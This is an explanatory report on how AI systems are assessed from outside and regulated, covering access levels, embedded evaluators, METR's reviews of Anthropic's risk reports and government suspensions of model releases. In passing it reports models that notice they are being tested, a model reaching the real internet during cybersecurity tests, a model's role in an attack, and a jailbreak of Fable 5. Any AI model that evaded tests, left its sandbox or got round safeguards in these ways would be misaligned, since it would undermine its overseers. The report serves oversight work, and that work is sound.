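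The pharmacy needs an outside pharmacist to check the answers about doses and a security tester to try to obtain another customer's prescriptions. Because it has already announced a launch date, it could ask a professional association to choose both assessors. It should pay the full fee before the work begins and let the assessors add their own scenarios. A second pharmacist could then regrade a random fifth of the answers.

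The developer of the advanced model should have the outside assessment completed before it publishes the weights. If it can't find a qualified assessor, the Code would let it go ahead after allowing for the extra uncertainty. That is too lenient for an irreversible release. The developer should keep the model on its own servers, where it can still be withdrawn, until somebody qualified has tested it.

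## How an outside assessment is carried out

Before testing starts, the pharmacy's outside pharmacist and security tester have to agree with the pharmacy on what they will examine, what they may see, how long they have and who decides what to publish. These terms largely determine how much they can learn. METR has to settle the same points with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Scope and contract

An assessor needs a question narrow enough to answer. "Is the chatbot safe?" is too broad, but a pharmacist could find out in a couple of weeks how often it recommends a dangerous dose to a parent who asks in Polish or English. The company usually proposes the question, so it can steer an assessor away from a known weakness without refusing any request. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should choose their own measures and adjust the scope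 when they find a problem.

The contract then covers money, people and secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for anyone who moves between an audit firm and a developer. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, though these rules would restrict their own employers.

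Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This vetting is sensible for people who will read unreleased material, although a developer could also use it to keep out a harsh critic. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

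Developers also have reason to ask about the assessor's own security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The pharmacy's contract needs only a page or two:

- The testers get the exact version that customers will use, and the pharmacy tells them if it changes.
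- The testers choose their own questions and may talk to any employee without a manager present.
- The pharmacy has ten working days to remove customers' data and details that would help a hacker, but it can't remove a finding because it is embarrassing.
- The testers may tell readers that something is missing and whether it affected their conclusions.
- If the pharmacy ends the work early, the testers may publish that fact.

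### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "black-box" access as the ability only to send prompts and read the answers. An auditor with this access can find individual failures but has little way to learn what causes them or to predict others.

With "white-box" access, the auditor can also use the model's weights and watch its internal activity. This makes attacks stronger because the auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which change to a prompt will shift the answer most. The auditor can also fine-tune the model. If a forbidden ability returns after a little training, the safeguards had only hidden it. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

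| Access | What the assessor can do | What the assessor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read answers | The product fails in the ways found | The causes, and failures that nobody triggered |
| A version without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How much harm is possible if someone gets past the safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
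| Internal reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers | Whether it wrote about being in a test or planned to deceive | Anything it didn't write down |
| Weights | Fine-tune the model, build stronger attacks, study its internal activity | Much more about whether an ability is absent or only hidden | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Staff and records | Interview people, read logs and incident reports | Whether the company does what it claims | What people conceal and nobody recorded |

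To keep the model's weights from leaking, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their calculations without giving them the weights. In both cases, the company still controls the equipment.

How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim being tested. A pharmacy's security tester needs test accounts and the login records, but could learn nothing useful from the model's weights. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights should let the assessor fine-tune the model first, because anyone who downloads the weights will be able to do the same.

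Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three limits to testing a finished model, even with full access: a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument because an assessor who received only the finished product would not have learned about the warnings OpenAI's staff had before the break-in.

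Assembling records for an outside assessor can reveal a problem before the assessor reads them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

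### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. Otherwise, a company can advertise that it "passed an audit" whether the auditor spent a week with the product or a year with the company's records.

| Level | Access and duration | Confidence | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
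| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Can support conclusions about that system if the information is accurate | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Can support conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
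| AAL-3 | Broader access to systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions | Higher than at AAL-2, but can't exclude serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved at the time, so most outside assessments fell short of the recommended minimum.

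AAL-4 is demanding because an auditor would have to know that the company isn't hiding anything important, such as a model it never disclosed. Documents and interviews can't establish that, so the auditor would probably also need to account for what the company's computers had been doing.

The levels describe what the auditor knows, and the public may learn much less. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies can publish a redacted summary while their boards and executives receive the full report.

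### Time and testing

Outside assessors have often had too little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so the published results probably understated what the models could do. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra but has four months for its newer project at OpenAI.

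Time also limits how much an assessor can read. In its larger search, Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people each reading one transcript a minute would need about 14 years to get through them, so Anthropic had Claude review them. An assessor who relies on such a search should check it, for instance by planting transcripts of known incidents and counting how many the AI finds.

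The assessor should run at least some tests of its own. Transluce may use its own tools on OpenAI's models, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. Readers can then tell a test that found nothing from one that OpenAI didn't allow.

### From findings to follow-up

The company normally sees a draft before publication. It may know that the assessor misread a log or tested the wrong version, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors. However, this process can turn into a negotiation over the conclusion.

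METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little catastrophic risk through automated AI research, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. In May 2026, METR published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences between them, so readers could see what had changed after the company replied (METR, 2026).

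Redactions are a harder problem because they keep readers from checking the assessor's judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

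METR's access still allowed the public to learn how close AI was estimated to be to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research, which the public report did not show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stated publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

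The assessor's work should continue after publication. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when they change. The pharmacy's report could be marked valid until the supplier replaces the model or the chatbot gains a new tool. The pharmacist should also return after a few months to check that the pharmacy made the promised repairs.

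### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low". The contents list of the *Risk Report* (2026) shows eight claims behind this rating, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

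On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made small changes but kept its conclusions.

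METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

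The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, a more capable successor may not be safe. Anthropic has released newer models since July, and a finding of safety based on good monitoring would have been more likely to hold for them.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they couldn't establish whether Anthropic had described its tests and incidents accurately or left something out. They could still usefully judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Anthropic's eight claims are hard for outsiders to weigh, and METR identified which kind of evidence it found convincing.

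### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with continuing access to at least some of its systems. Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and workspace and that Anthropic can require certain redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

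A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for six people over four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence; Apollo can't freely publish what staff tell it |
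| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests, for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
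| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The models' internal activity | Goodfire publishes some lessons, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. It has no general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which has the same effect as a veto on those results. This restriction would cover a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so someone above the company's managers will know about any problem with an internal model, even if the public doesn't.

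Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain its working conditions and their limits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so to readers.

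In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't keep this promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Even so, the assessors will see unreleased models and training records that outsiders seldom saw before, so the programme is an improvement on a few days' testing just before release.

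Goodfire is the least independent of the assessors. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do useful safety work, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as an outside check.

METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, ties that could disqualify a financial auditor.

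Gyges is right about the lack of authority, which only a law could fix. The claim that METR is not a meaningful check is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it probably doesn't depend on one developer's money. The friendships are harder to dismiss, though rotating staff between companies might help.

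### Contact with staff and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell an assessor which records to ask for. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used staff interviews as well as internal documents and written answers.

Who chooses the employees to be interviewed strongly affects whether an assessor learns of a problem. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about one. An assessor who talks to 20 employees picked at random has about an 18% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero. If any employee may approach the assessor in confidence, only one of the ten has to come forward.

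At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. MPR News reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to raise a concern privately still has reason to hesitate.

By then, employees had another reason to hesitate. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".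 The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company may discipline someone who gives an assessor material outside the agreed terms. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Those communications could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less. Companies can reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may share with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

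### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

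The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other dates. By 31 December each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

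Stan notes that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The announced commitments also don't specify who counts as an external auditor, what the auditor may see, whether it must publish anything or what a company must do about a bad finding. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 with a consultancy that never sees an unreleased model.

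The deadline is also tight for a company that has no assessor yet. It had 19 working days after the meeting, excluding Christmas Day, and the EU's Code suggests 20 for a public call for evaluators alone. Anthropic and OpenAI already have assessors, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded programme as meeting the accord. For the other four companies, the first useful evidence will be the terms they publish.

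### Signs of a weak outside assessment

A reader can spot many weak assessments from the description of the work, before reaching the findings:

- The company names the assessor but not the version tested, the dates or the kind of access.
- The assessor saw only the finished product, yet draws conclusions about how the company trains or monitors its models.
- The company chose the tests, or the assessor only reran the company's own.
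- The assessor asked for something important and didn't get it, and the report leaves readers to assume it wasn't needed.
- The company could block publication or remove findings, and the assessor may not disclose whether it did.
- Every employee interviewed came from a list the company drew up.
- The assessor hopes for further work from the company, or for a sale to it, and doesn't mention this.
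- The company quotes "low risk" in its publicity and omits the reason. METR's agreement with Anthropic would mislead anyone who didn't know that it rested mainly on the limits of the July models.
- Nobody has agreed to come back after the next major update.

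## How governments have stopped or delayed releases

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models it had released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and Irish officials have delayed launches by asking for documents. Since 2023 China has also made the developers of many public chatbots wait for a regulator before releasing them.

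A company can prepare for a government to stop or delay a release only if it knows what the government will look at. China publishes its pass marks, while the US government keeps its criteria secret.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess the service's security and complete a filing or registration through the local internet regulator (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*). China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already combined filing with a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026).

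A company that offers its own model files it with the national regulator, while one whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed registers with the local office. A Chinese pharmacy that bought its chatbot's model from a supplier would normally take the second, shorter route, and would have to show customers the model's name and filing number.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Given these numbers, the rule evidently covers ordinary chatbots as well as news services. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so each total rose by about 500 in ten months.

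For most companies that succeed, the system means a delay. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) puts the average filing time at two months in Beijing, where officials offer applicants individual guidance. But the regulator announces only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies failed, gave up or changed their product to get through.

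China also acts against products already in use. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two official lists, so the lists cover only part of what people use.

### The pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025

The technical requirements are in a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but the standard's introduction explains that it supports filing and registration. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these figures:

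| What the tester checks | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
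| Training data, by hand | None | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main text requires the 90% mark. The question banks, sample sizes and refusal marks come from an appendix of reference methods, so a company has somewhat more room to depart from them.

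Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, endangering someone's health, and giving inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The standard uses a single score to cover both political censorship and consumer safety. None of the 31 risks deals specifically with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which the EU's Code requires developers to assess.

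A model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. The set of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. In a sample of 300 of these questions, it may refuse no more than 15.

The standard lets a company run the tests itself, without an outside assessor. It applies to service providers and also serves as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models. A company that prepares only with its own question bank could therefore still fail.

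### A 90% score on 1,000 questions

A model passes the main test with up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The chance of passing depends on how often the model gives unacceptable answers across all the questions the tester could have drawn:

| True rate of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The sample is large enough to reliably distinguish a model at 8% from one at 12%. But the standard does not limit attempts, so a company whose model is at 11% could draw a new sample each time and would have about a 43% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

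A pass is also weak evidence about any single risk, because the score is an average. The bank may contain as few as 20 questions about endangering someone's health, and a random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about ten of them. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all of those would lose only about one percentage point.

The tester chooses questions that are likely to provoke unacceptable answers, and most customers don't ask such questions. A 10% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. Whether the rate is high or low, it can't be converted into a number of harmful answers after launch.

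A 90% acceptance criterion would be useless for the pharmacy because it allows a 10% failure rate, twenty times the 0.5% that was already too high for a launch. The pharmacy would need a separate test of doses with a much stricter limit.

Still, the standard has an advantage over most European and American rules, because a company can use it to build the question banks and find out before applying whether its model is likely to pass. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its developers compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

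### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The GDPR lets an authority impose such a limit temporarily. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT there without processing what users typed, so it blocked access from Italy, although the order hadn't mentioned taking the chatbot offline.

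Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. It added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.

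In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began, after adding clearer notices, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and a question about age at sign-up. The block produced these changes quickly, but the age question does little to stop a child who is willing to lie, and the Garante left proper age verification for later.

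The case continued for three more years. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

The annulment concerned the fine, so it couldn't undo the original block. A general weakness of urgent orders is that a regulator can stop a product in a day, while the company may wait years for a court to decide whether the regulator was right about the law.

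The rules the Garante applied were public before ChatGPT launched, but how they applied to chatbots was far from settled. Regulators in other member states had the same regulation and left ChatGPT running. The Garante used its power again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, after the companies behind it argued that European law did not apply to them.

### Launches delayed by questions from Ireland

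Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their main regulator under the GDPR. The commission has delayed two well-known launches without formally banning either.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. The Commission said that Google had told it of the plan only recently and had supplied neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment. Google postponed the launch and released Bard on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report to the Commission after three months.

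Google could have avoided Bard's delay in Europe by having the Article 35 assessment ready and showing it to the regulator in the spring. Instead, Europeans waited while people in about 180 other countries and territories were already using the product.

The second delay lasted much longer. Meta planned to start training its AI in late June 2024 on the public posts of European adults, but the Irish regulator asked it to wait. On 14 June Meta postponed the training and announced that it would not launch its AI assistant in Europe for the time being, saying that the product would be second-rate without local data. Meta released a limited version, without image generation, in March 2025. It began the training two months later, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form.

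It is unclear how much of the nine-month delay the regulator caused. The request concerned the training data, and Meta eventually launched the assistant without training it on Europeans' posts. Meta could perhaps have done the same in 2024. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays that are partly their own choice.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101.

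Before that point, the Act allows the AI Office to ask for documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer would therefore usually have several chances to fix a problem.

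The criteria are less clear. The Commission may require additional safeguards only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect strong evidence for the harsher measure, though the Act doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be.

The Commission has had this power under Article 93 since 2 August 2026 and has not announced any use of it. Its requests for information to developers that summer and autumn were an early step in the procedure. For now, the power is most likely to influence developers that want to avoid being the first case.

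### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

The American cases followed one another within a few weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to invited organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both; Anthropic switches them off |
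| 26 June | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 8 July | *Axios* reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The White House completes its framework for reviewing models and keeps it secret |

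The order came after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking abilities. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to PBS.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes the procedure in the final order. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before the public does.

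Each step is voluntary for the developer. The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, an online journal on national security law, the president couldn't have created such a requirement through this order, because it invokes no statute that would support one.

Levi and colleagues found no penalties for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their launch plans. Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. How useful the 30 days are depends on whether the government has the staff to use them and tells the developer what it finds.

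### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models a week after the order, before the government had set up any of the arrangements the order called for. The company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

The legal basis was export control. American law can treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed" export. Digital Applied's consultancy blog post *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) identifies the document as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government's later letter is consistent with this. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude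 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes it as stating that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports.

The restriction did not cover American citizens, but to keep serving them Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user, including each employee of each corporate customer. It therefore disabled both models for everyone. As in Italy, the government had not banned the product outright, but the company had no practical way to comply without switching it off. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

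The government has cited national security but explained its reasons only in outline. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials feared people could get round the models' safeguards. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision. It calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

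Anthropic complied but disputed the decision the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the company, the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had provided only oral evidence of one possible jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

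Anthropic also said that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had never promised that the safeguards were perfect. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, all leading developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

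Anthropic's argument is strong if the company described the evidence accurately. Under the marginal-risk rule, a bypass is a poor reason to recall a model if it gives attackers nothing they can't get from another one. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and it could only say which report it believed the government had relied on. Officials may have had other information.

The government's worry was also reasonable in principle, because only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A jailbreak that looks narrow might lead somebody to a broader one within days. But the government had no published rule about how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action, which would have let outsiders judge whether this one qualified.

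The jailbreak doesn't explain the whole directive. A way round Fable 5's filters would have been little evidence of danger from the invited organisations that used Mythos 5. The directive makes more sense if the government was also worried about foreign access to the underlying abilities, but it hasn't publicly made that argument in any detail.

### How the government lifted the controls

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions in two stages. In a letter dated 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again. The government technology site MeriTalk reported that these partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

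On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The most visible was the addition of new classifiers to block harmful cybersecurity requests. Fable 5 already passed some sensitive questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and MeriTalk reports that some routine coding and debugging would also go to that model for several weeks.

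It's hard to tell how much the classifiers improved safety. They presumably made the reported technique harder to use, but neither side has published a test of the model before and after the change. The change also left honest programmers with a less capable model for some of their ordinary work.

Because Anthropic complied, no court ruled on whether export law can be used this way, and the government could try it again.

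Some critics doubted that safety was the real motive. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the directive came from concern about safety or hostility to Anthropic. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that hostility was not the only motive, although the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and had given Anthropic an order after its launch.

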